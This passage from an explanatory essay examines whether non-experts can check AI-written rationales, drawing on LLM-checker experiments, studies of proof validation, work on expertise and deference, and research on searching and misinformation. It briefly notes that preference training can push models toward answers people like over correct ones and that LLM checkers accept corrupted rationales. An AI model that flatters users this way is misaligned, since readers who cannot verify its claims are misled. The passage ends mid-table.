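Zhang and Wu had people examine a sample of 48 supposedly corrupted rationales to see which verdicts were mistakes. Of these rationales, 42 contained a genuine corruption. In 13 of the 42, the checker had rejected a right answer because its rationale was bad. One of these rationales placed Fiorello La Guardia, a mayor of New York, in Chicago. In another 16, the checker accepted the output despite the corruption. In the remaining 13, the corruption had also affected whether the answer was correct, or the rejection was appropriate.

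A checker is right to reject a correct answer with a bad rationale if its job is to approve the two together. Zhang and Wu therefore reran 100 of the questions and asked for separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the whole. With corrupted rationales, the checker judged the answer supported in 84–90% of cases but the rationale faithful to the evidence in only 11–12%. Its verdict on the whole closely followed its verdict on the rationale. So the model could often judge the answer separately from the rationale when it had to assess both.

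The checker's acceptances are more worrying. A human annotator looked at ten outputs that the checker had accepted with corrupted rationales, without knowing what the model had decided, and rejected or marked unclear nine of them. Zhang and Wu chose this small sample to contain many difficult cases, so it confirms that the error happens, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

Results also varied between models. On one set of questions, corrupted rationales changed the verdict in 75–77% of cases for a Qwen model, 28% for a Claude model and 2–8% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and Wu suggest that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, may have looked for support in the passages itself and largely ignored the rationale. The experiment does not measure how people respond, and its checkers were given the passages they needed, which many non-experts don't have.

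### Words with more than one meaning

Two careful readers may also disagree because they understand a sentence differently. Suppose the medical rationale had included the phrase "a false alarm rate of 5%". This could mean that 5% of healthy people test positive, or that 5% of positive results are false. On the second reading, the woman has a 95% chance of being ill, and the conclusion is reasonable. A reader who takes the phrase this way will accept a rationale that another reader correctly rejects.

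Researchers in natural language inference, who study whether people or machines judge one sentence to follow from another, often encounter such disagreements. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into ten categories, covering uncertain meanings, unclear instructions and the behaviour of the people judging. For example, readers may disagree about whether "technological advances" implies advances in electronics, or about whether "sober" refers to alcohol or to other drugs. *Distributed NLI* (2021) notes that people cannot reach a consensus on some pairs of sentences. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence before judging what follows from it.

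When several terms are ambiguous, the meaning of one can restrict the meanings of the others. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) studies how hard it is to find a consistent reading. The paper examines whether an AI system could verify that it has correctly interpreted the rules meant to govern it. In a simplified version, each ambiguous term has exactly two possible meanings, and a list of constraints forbids some combinations. The problem is to decide whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

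Young's example is a system with instructions to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy:

- "Helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data externally or not recording conversations.

A system that does what users request must be able to record conversations, because it needs the history. A system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against what they asked for. Three terms with two meanings each give eight combinations, and five of them satisfy both of these constraints. Each extra term doubles the number of combinations, so n terms give 2ⁿ.

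Young proved that the general problem is NP-complete, like Fortnow's Facebook problem, so an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two truth values into the term's two meanings, and each condition into a constraint. A consistent reading then exists exactly when the original conditions can all be satisfied. If P ≠ NP, no method can efficiently determine in every case whether a consistent reading exists.

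However, if the author states what each term means, a verifier can quickly check that reading against each constraint. The stated reading is a certificate, but it proves only that the terms can have consistent meanings. It does not show that the instructions or premises are true, or that other readers will understand them the same way.

A reader who wants to know what a text means may care more about whether all consistent readings agree than about finding one. In Young's example they disagree, because "honest" can take either meaning. An ambiguity, like a flaw in a program, is easier to prove than to rule out, because two conflicting readings are enough to prove it. Young conjectures that deciding whether all readings agree is harder than finding one consistent reading, but has not proved it.

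The NP-completeness result is little guide to how hard ordinary reading is, because it concerns the worst case as the number of terms grows, and most rationales contain few ambiguous terms that depend on one another. Even 20 terms with two possible meanings each give only about a million combinations, which a computer can try quickly. Each constraint in Young's example links two terms, and computer scientists have an efficient method for all problems of that form. So Young's suggestion that a system cannot be verifying complex rules completely if it responds quickly holds only for sufficiently large and difficult cases.

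Young recognises that typical cases may be easier, but argues that safety depends on the worst case because adversaries look for it. An adversary could write a long text full of interlocking ambiguities, but the reader could refuse to accept it. Adversaries also have simpler options, such as a short ambiguous phrase. "A false alarm rate of 5%" has only two readings, which a reader could work through quickly, but the reader may never think of the second one.

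### A rationale can still be useful evidence

Someone who accepts all these differences can still reasonably prefer an answer with a rationale to one without. If an AI system says only that the woman almost certainly has the disease, a layperson has little to examine. The rationale gives them two figures to look up and an inference to ask a statistician about. Once someone supplies the illness rate, the layperson can check the arithmetic with a calculator. The premises still need support, but the layperson no longer has to investigate everything that might bear on the diagnosis.

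Zhang and Wu's results offer some support for this. When a corrupted rationale led the checker to reject an output, the checker named the corrupted detail in its notes in 65–79% of cases. A specific false statement gave it something to compare with the evidence. Zhang and Wu recommend treating a rationale as a set of claims to test. Their review of 100 unaltered rationales suggests this is worthwhile, since 11 contained errors that made them unfaithful to the evidence.

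A list of claims helps less when the problem is an omission. A diligent reader could look up the 95% and the 5%, find that both are correct, and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

How much a rationale helps depends on how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of a system's answers are right, and that a checker who has read the rationales accepts 90% of the right answers (the hit rate) and 60% of the wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 720 right ones and 120 wrong ones. About 86% of the accepted answers are then right, compared with 80% if the checker had accepted everything, but one in seven is still wrong. With certificates and a sound verifier, all the accepted answers would be right.

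## Can non-experts follow the steps and notice what is missing?

Mathematical proofs are a good test of how well people check rationales because they are the kind of prose closest to a certificate. Their terms have exact definitions, each step is supposed to follow with certainty from earlier ones, and readers don't need outside evidence to confirm it. But most proofs are still written explanations that a person has to read and judge. If people struggle to check short proofs, they will probably find it harder to check an argument about a medicine or a contract, which also depends on facts outside the text.

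### Four arguments about multiples of 3

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. Four were studying mathematics and four were training to teach it in secondary schools. They read four short arguments for one theorem and decided whether each proved it. Students from an earlier year had written the arguments for a take-home test.

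The theorem is that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. For example, 36 is a multiple of 3, and so is its square root, 6. The students first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two of them succeeded. The other six were non-experts on this question, although they knew much more mathematics than most people.

One of the four arguments works. Its author supposes that n is not a multiple of 3. Then n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. The author squares both:

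(3k + 1)² = 9k² + 6k + 1 = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 9k² + 12k + 4 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

In both cases n² is one more than a multiple of 3, so it is not a multiple of 3. Therefore n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

The other three arguments fail:

- The muddled argument: the author treats odd and even numbers separately, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and uses n for two different numbers in the same equation.
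- The argument with a gap: the author writes n × n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n.
- The converse: the author assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is too. This is true, but it is the theorem backwards.

The eight students initially gave 32 verdicts, of which 15 were correct (46%), 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden conclude that the students did no better than chance. That conclusion is slightly harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite verdicts were correct, but guessing could easily produce that score with so few verdicts.

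The students had the most trouble with the argument that proved the converse of the theorem. On first reading, only two rejected it and four accepted it. One student who still accepted it at the end wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand. Each line looked reasonable to her, but she did not compare the author's assumptions with those in the theorem.

Most of the errors students found were in notation or algebra. In the muddled argument, one line contains four mistakes, and most students spent a long time trying to make sense of it without noticing that it doesn't affect whether the argument works. Yet when asked how they read proofs, students described careful methods, such as checking that each step follows and rereading the text.

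Only two students identified the last argument as a proof of the converse, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves. This is weak evidence against the idea that checking an argument is easier than finding one, because it involves only two students, but the students who could explain the flaw were those who didn't need the argument. Proving the theorem didn't always help, either. One of the two had made a false start on her own proof and then wrongly saw the same mistake in the muddled argument.

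The students improved a lot when they reread the arguments, and by the end of the interviews 26 of the 32 verdicts (81%) were correct. The interviewer did not accept "unsure" as a final verdict, but this explains little of the gain, since 23 verdicts were already correct just before the students gave their final ones.

But they had help. The interviewer, who was also their course instructor, asked them to explain their reasoning, answered questions about how mathematicians write proofs, and encouraged them to keep thinking, but never told them whether an argument was a proof. One student first accepted the argument for the converse as a proof, and the interviewer kept asking about it. After half a minute of silence, she decided it wasn't a proof, and later explained that the author had started in the wrong place. The instructor knew which arguments deserved more thought, but someone checking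 an AI system's rationale on their own would not have that guidance.

### Where experts look

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments to 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at a British university. They added two longer arguments and told participants that these had been submitted to a mathematics journal. Participants read on a screen that recorded their eye movements, took as long as they liked, and judged each argument valid or invalid.

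| Argument | Problem | Students who accepted it (of 18) | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders of 1 and 2 | None, according to Selden and Selden | 11 | 7 |
| Muddled cases | Several clear mistakes | 9 | 0 |
| Gap | No reason given for the main step | 4 | 5 |
| Converse | Proves a different statement | 11 | 0 |
| The integral of 1/x | Experts disagree | 11 | 6 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | One false step | 8 | 0 |

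The false step in the last argument is the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, does not. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, while 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes. The students accepted these in 28 of 54 cases (52%) and accepted the sound argument about remainders 61% of the time, a gap of only about 9 percentage points. The mathematicians accepted none of the three, and 58% of them accepted the sound one, a gap of 58 points. These figures are rough because they rest on a single sound argument.

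The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in how long they took to read the arguments, but the students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent roughly the same number of minutes on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words. Words such as "suppose", "then" and "therefore" show what the author is assuming and what is supposed to follow from it. A student could check all the algebra in the converse argument without noticing that it proves the wrong statement.

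The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, averaging 79 moves per argument against the students' 53. Most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for unstated reasons why one line followed from the previous one. To test this, they marked the lines in the argument about primes that needed such a reason, which included lines that draw a conclusion but not lines that define a new number.

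They then counted how often each reader looked from a line to the one before it and back. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times when the line needed a reason than when it did not, and the students did it 5.0 more times. So the students also looked back more where there was something to work out, but put less effort into it. Eye movements do not show what a reader is thinking, so some of these glances may have had other purposes.

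The experts did not always agree on whether an argument was a proof. In this experiment, 5 of the 12 mathematicians rejected the argument that Selden and Selden considered sound. One thought that its author had most of the ingredients but had put them in the wrong order. The mathematicians split evenly on the argument about the integral of 1/x, and some worried about assumptions the author had not stated. Selden and Selden had written that mathematicians agree remarkably well on this, but they had not tested any mathematicians.

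Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreement. Some mathematicians may have seen problems that others missed. If so, a short discussion would probably have settled the matter. Or the mathematicians may have had different standards for how much an author can leave out. They all rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, and disagreed about arguments where they had to decide whether the author had explained enough.

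### How mathematicians rebuild missing steps

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Keith Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they read the four student arguments and then as many of four more advanced ones as time allowed. All eight rejected the muddled argument, the converse, and the argument about primes that fooled many of the British students.

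Across the eight interviews, there were 225 occasions when a mathematician read a statement that needed to follow from earlier ones. They accepted 122 of these statements immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. In the remaining 77 cases they accepted the statement only after working out a reason for it:

- In 15 cases, they produced what amounted to a small proof.
- In 33, they gave an informal argument based on the properties of the numbers involved.
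- In 19, they relied on examples.
- In 10, they did something that fitted none of these groups.

One of the advanced proofs includes the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. One mathematician confirmed this algebraically by showing that the square of any odd number leaves remainder 1. Another tried squaring 5, 6, 7 and 8, noticed that the remainders were always 0 or 1, tested 24 as well, and moved on. In two cases, a mathematician accepted a general claim after trying a single example.

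Trying a few examples worked reasonably well here because the mathematicians knew which ones to try, though it would not count as proof in a journal. When one of them checked a claim about writing whole numbers using powers of 2, he tried powers of 2 first, then odd numbers, then even numbers that are not powers of 2. A non-expert could also try examples but would be less likely to choose the ones that expose a false claim.

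Even experts who could fill a gap in a proof disagreed about whether the proof was acceptable. In the student argument with a gap, the student concludes from n × n = 3x that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians saw that a standard theorem would justify this step: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers being multiplied. Five judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one said he could not decide. They didn't know whether the student's class had already proved that theorem and could therefore use it without comment.

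Four of the mathematicians also told Weber that they would be quicker to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. This is a sensible way to save time when the author's reputation is a good guide. But an AI system can write like an expert even when its reasoning is unsound, and a reader who gives it the benefit of the doubt may supply a justification that the system never had.

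### Arguments with an unstated premise

An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, because people leave out what they expect their listeners to know. For example, a tenant who says, "The landlord gave me only two weeks' notice, so I don't have to leave yet," is assuming that the law or the contract requires more than two weeks.

A reader has to work out which unstated premise would complete an argument, and there may be several. The student who went from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" may have been relying on the theorem about prime numbers, or on the false belief that any number that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied together. For example, 4 divides 6 × 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. The student would write the same line with either premise, so a generous reader can supply the true one without noticing that the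 student may have relied on the false one.

An omission is usually harder to find than a false step because nothing on the page marks it. Readers can test the false claim about primes, and trying 5, 9 and 13 is enough to refute it. If an author leaves out a premise, the reader first has to realise that the argument needs one. If an author leaves out a contrary fact, such as a later clause that cancels the one they quoted, even looking for missing premises may not help, because every stated step can be correct. The reader has to know about the later clause already or go looking for it.

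The proof experiments seem to contradict this. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, 14 of the 18 students rejected the argument with a gap, while only 7 to 10 rejected each of the three with clear mistakes. But the gap is unusually easy to see. The argument is only a few lines long, its key conclusion appears suddenly, and readers saw it just after a much fuller argument for the same theorem.

Some students may also have rejected the argument because they could not follow it, which is the reason one student gave in Selden and Selden's interviews. Weber describes an earlier study in which he and Lara Alcock gave a flawed proof to 13 mathematics undergraduates. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. A reader who rejects whatever they can't follow will catch some gaps, but will also reject sound arguments they find too difficult.

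So readers can sometimes notice a gap between two lines when the second clearly does not follow from the first. The experiments on proofs provide much less evidence about omissions that leave the text reading smoothly. Two older psychology experiments address such omissions more directly.

### Causes and arguments left off the page

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of how people use fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

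People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the three branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so it should have received about 47%, but this group gave it 14%. When the researchers removed the other three named branches instead, "all other problems" should have received about 61%, but it got 23%.

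Participants allowed for some of what was missing, but far too little. Experienced car mechanics also allowed too little, although they knew the missing causes well. Part of the shortfall may come from how people sorted the causes, since someone could reasonably count an ignition fault as an engine problem if the tree had no branch for ignition. Still, participants had a reminder that readers of a rationale rarely get, because the tree included a branch for all the causes it had not named.

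People may also adjust too little when they know that someone has left things out. In 1996, Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky reported experiments in which people read the background facts of legal disputes. Some then read the arguments for one side only, and others read those for both. All of them predicted how jurors who had heard the whole case would decide.

People who had read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side in their predictions, even though they knew they had heard half the case and could have worked out much of the other half from the background facts. They were more confident than people who had read both sides, although their predictions were generally less accurate. A one-sided case contains fewer conflicts, so it is easier to make into a convincing story. Asking people to consider how strong the other side's case was reduced the bias but did not eliminate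 it.

A rationale is normally one-sided because it is written to support an answer the author has already given. The experiment suggests that warning readers about this is not enough. Asking them to think about the opposing case may help more, but they can only consider objections they know of or can work out.

### What twenty steps do to a careful checker

Even when every problem is on the page, small error rates can add up over a long rationale. Suppose each rationale has 20 steps, and a flawed rationale has exactly one bad step. A checker catches the bad step 70% of the time, wrongly flags each good step 5% of the time, and accepts a rationale only if they flag nothing. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes on different steps are independent.

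- A sound rationale passes if the checker flags none of its 20 good steps, which happens with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.
- A flawed rationale passes if the checker misses the bad step and flags none of the 19 good ones, which happens with probability 0.30 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.11.

If half of all rationales are sound, the chance that a rationale is sound once it has passed is:

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.11) ≈ 0.76

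A pass raises the chance that the rationale is sound from 50% to 76%, so about one in four rationales that pass is still flawed. The checker also rejects 64% of the sound ones. A rejection is weaker evidence than a pass, because it lowers the chance that the rationale is sound only from 50% to 42%.

A pass is equally strong evidence that a rationale is sound whether the rationale is long or short. Sound and flawed rationales have the same number of steps and differ in only one. The checker accepts that step 95% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is bad, so sound rationales pass about 3.2 times as often as flawed ones, however many other steps there are. But fewer sound rationales pass as length increases, from 77% with 5 steps to 13% with 40.

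A checker could deal with this by rechecking each step they flag. If that cut wrong flags from 5% to 1% of good steps without affecting how often they caught bad steps, 82% of sound rationales would pass. But the chance that a rationale that passed was sound would rise only from 76% to 77%. To make a pass more informative, the checker has to catch more of the bad steps. If they caught 90% of them and still wrongly flagged 5% of good steps, a rationale that passed would have a 90% chance of being sound.

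Omissions are a much bigger problem. Suppose that all 20 stated steps are good, but the author has left out a fact that overturns the conclusion, and the checker notices the omission only 10% of the time. The flawed rationale then passes 32% of the time, compared with 36% for a sound one. A pass raises the chance that the rationale is sound from 50% to just 53%, even though the checker judges the stated steps as well as before.

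In practice, a checker's mistakes are rarely independent. A reader who finds one passage confusing may wrongly flag several good steps in it. Wrong flags would then fall in fewer rationales, and more of the sound ones would pass. But a flawed rationale may contain several bad steps that all depend on the same misunderstanding. A checker who shares that misunderstanding could miss all of them, so additional bad steps would not make the flaw much easier to catch.

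### Can training help?

Poor reading habits may partly explain poor checking. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis suggest that many students can reason correctly about proofs but do not read them thoroughly enough. They cite research in which students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted arguments they did not find fully convincing. If reading habits are the problem, a little training might help a lot.

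In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested this kind of training with 76 mathematics undergraduates. Half spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught them to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines and what they already knew. The other half read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied the same proof, commented on it line by line, and took a comprehension test.

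The trained students gave an average of 11.5 useful explanations, compared with 5.8 for the untrained students. They also gave about twice as many explanations that drew on definitions or theorems missing from the text, as readers must do to fill a gap. Their test scores were 0.95 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trained student would have done better than about 83% of the untrained students.

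In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that training made students concentrate harder and move their attention around the proof more often, as mathematicians do. In a third, 15 minutes of training during a lecture improved students' understanding of proofs, and they still had an advantage when retested about three weeks later.

Giving readers more explanation seems to work less well than teaching them to produce their own. Hodds and colleagues review an experiment in which students who studied a proof with a recorded commentary and arrows linking related lines later remembered less than students who studied the plain text. In another experiment, a proof laid out in levels, with the main ideas first, helped students summarise it but did not improve other aspects of their understanding. Adding detail to an AI system's rationale may therefore not make it easier to check, especially if readers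 treat the detail as a substitute for working through the argument.

These results support training, but they do not show that it helps people catch mistakes. The test measured how well students understood a correct proof, and no student in the first experiment had to decide whether an argument was flawed. Looking for the reason behind each line should expose some lines that have no good reason. It could also make readers better at inventing reasons for steps that are wrong. Selden and Selden's interviews are more direct evidence that readers can learn to reject bad arguments, but they involved only eight students, and an instructor prompted them.

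The researchers also chose a proof that required only mathematics the students already knew. Trained students could work out missing reasons because they had the definitions and theorems they needed. A patient reading the rationale about a positive medical test cannot work out the missing illness rate from the text.

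## How can non-experts judge premises they cannot test?

The patient could ask her doctor for the illness rate, and she would probably accept the answer without seeing the survey it came from. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this can be rational. Hardwig, a philosopher, believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

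His argument concerns an expert, a layperson and a claim. The expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layperson has none of those reasons, but does have good reasons to think that the expert has them, perhaps because the expert has spent years researching the subject. Hardwig held that the layperson is then rational to believe the claim, even if the layperson:

- has not done the research
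- could not do it, and perhaps could never learn to
- cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is
- cannot even understand that evidence.

He defended this mainly by pointing to what follows if we deny it. In a society with a lot of specialised knowledge, people can gather the evidence for only a small part of what they believe. If rational belief required them to have the evidence themselves, they would become less rational as their society learned more.

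Experts would have this problem too. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that a layperson may raise objections but should let the expert judge them. If he is right, a patient who thinks she has found a flaw in a medical rationale should usually trust the doctor's judgement over her own. He allowed exceptions when the layperson has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. He also accepted that a layperson cannot settle a question by deferring when the best experts disagree, or when she cannot find out who the experts are.

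*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes the claim that the layperson has no evidence, arguing that a good reason to trust an expert is itself evidence for what the expert believes. Either way, a layperson checking a rationale needs good reasons to trust its author, and confidently stated premises alone do not provide them.

### What a novice can assess

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked where those reasons could come from. He imagined a novice listening to two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice does not know enough about the subject to settle the matter and has no time to become an expert.

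Goldman called a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Some esoteric statements use technical terms that the novice doesn't know, while others are easy to understand but impossible for them to assess. In the medical rationale, "She tested positive" is exoteric for the patient, who has seen the result. "The test detects 95% of cases" is esoteric for her, although she understands every word.

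An argument can support its conclusion for a novice in two ways. With direct support, the novice has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. This is difficult when the novice cannot test the premises, and the novice is often poorly placed to judge the inference too. With indirect support, the novice uses the way a speaker argues as evidence of how much the speaker knows. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never has a reply. The novice can notice this without being able to judge the answers, and it is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

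Arguments are one of the five sources of evidence he listed. The other four are agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts copy one another. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims in some field and 40% of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, learning that this expert accepts a claim doubles the odds that it is true, so a novice who began at 50% should move to 67%. When a second expert agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

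P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is true) / P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is false)

If the second expert is equally good and makes independent mistakes, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and the novice should move to 80%. If the second expert believes whatever the first one believes, the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, and the novice should stay at 67%. Goldman pointed out that even a second expert who follows the first only some of the time adds nothing, as long as they are just as likely to follow when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

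An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

He thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Judging them seems to require knowledge that a novice lacks, since someone has to know which past answers were right. He replied that a statement only experts can check (esoteric) can later become one that novices can check too (exoteric). Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the car runs after the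 repair. A person who keeps getting such answers right, when many wrong answers were possible, probably has some expertise.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* replies that using such criteria in any depth takes expertise. Someone checking a researcher's credentials, for example, has to know which institutions and journals deserve respect. Goldman had already conceded that novices often lack the information they need. For instance, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's past cases.

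### When the author is an AI model

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems relate to their users much as experts relate to laypeople. The systems outperform their users in particular areas, and the users often cannot follow how a system reached its output, even when the system is highly reliable. How far do the same five kinds of evidence help someone judge such a system?

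Of the ways people judge human experts, checking their track record carries over best to AI models. Lange sets out an argument philosophers have long made about human authorities, that if someone reliably outperforms you, your best chance of being right is to adopt their view in place of your own. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than anyone tests a family doctor, by asking it thousands of questions with known answers. But the result is an average, so if a model is right 95% of the time on questions like yours, you have the same reason to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. The test questions may also differ from yours in ways you cannot see, and each new version of the model has to be tested again.

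Published test results and expert evaluations also take the place of credentials. A layperson reading them has to trust whoever chose the questions and marked the answers.

It is easy to get several AI answers that agree and to give that agreement too much weight. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some became more confident when it gave the same answer several times. But a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it, so the repetition adds little evidence. Asking a different model is better, though two models trained on much of the same text may share the mistake.

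Bias takes a different form in a model, which earns no fee from its answer. Lange notes that some narrow AI systems are free of human biases and fatigue. But the company that sells the model has commercial interests, and training can favour answers that people like over correct ones. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and point out that training on human preferences would encourage models to write them.

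Non-experts must then judge the argument itself, but a person using a chatbot usually hears only one side, so they cannot see whether an opponent would have had an answer. Fluency doesn't help them either, because the model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

### Half an hour with the whole web

A reader who cannot judge the author can still look up the premises. This often works for simple facts, but much less often for hard scientific questions. In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in each subject wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching. Other experts in the subject then tried them, and so did highly skilled people from outside it, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

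According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The experts got 65%, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognised their own errors or flaws in the question. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, the non-experts knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%.

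The non-experts in this test had to answer questions themselves rather than check an answer someone else had supplied. A rationale might have named the right formula or mechanism, giving them something definite to search for. On the other hand, they only had to recognise the right answer among four options, and half an hour of searching rarely enabled them to do so. Since the questions were chosen to resist searching, the result is weak evidence of how well people can look up ordinary facts.

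Researchers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better. On questions this hard, a non-expert who overrules a strong model after half an hour of searching is probably making a mistake. That supports Hardwig's advice to defer, but it doesn't help the non-expert find the answers that the model still gets wrong.

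### When searching makes things worse

Searching can also leave people more convinced of something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which people in the United States judged popular news articles. In some, the researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online before deciding. In the others, the same people judged each article before and after searching. Six professional fact-checkers also judged the articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

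In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. It often had the same effect on true articles. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column gives the change in discrimination, which is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Discrimination |
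|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles 3–6 months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, Google searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 | about +4 |

Several of these differences in discrimination could easily be due to chance, and they are not all in the same direction. The increase in belief is much more consistent. Searching mainly made people more likely to believe what they had read, whether or not it was true. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed to "false".

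Unreliable search results may be one reason. In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record what Google returned. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for a true article. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not randomly assign people to good or bad results, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the difference in belief.

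Search wording also mattered. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned unreliable results, while 63% of those that included "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so it led people to sites that made the same claim. Someone who pastes a premise from a rationale into a search engine could also be led to unreliable sites that repeat it.

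Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched videos containing false claims and then searched online, and their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with. Plenty of reliable information about COVID-19 was also available, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same was true in the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, where belief rose.

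### Sources that people don't open

An AI system can attach sources to its answer so that users don't have to search for them. Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an AI system that the researchers had invented. Theta's answers were right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

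The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. This is why people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
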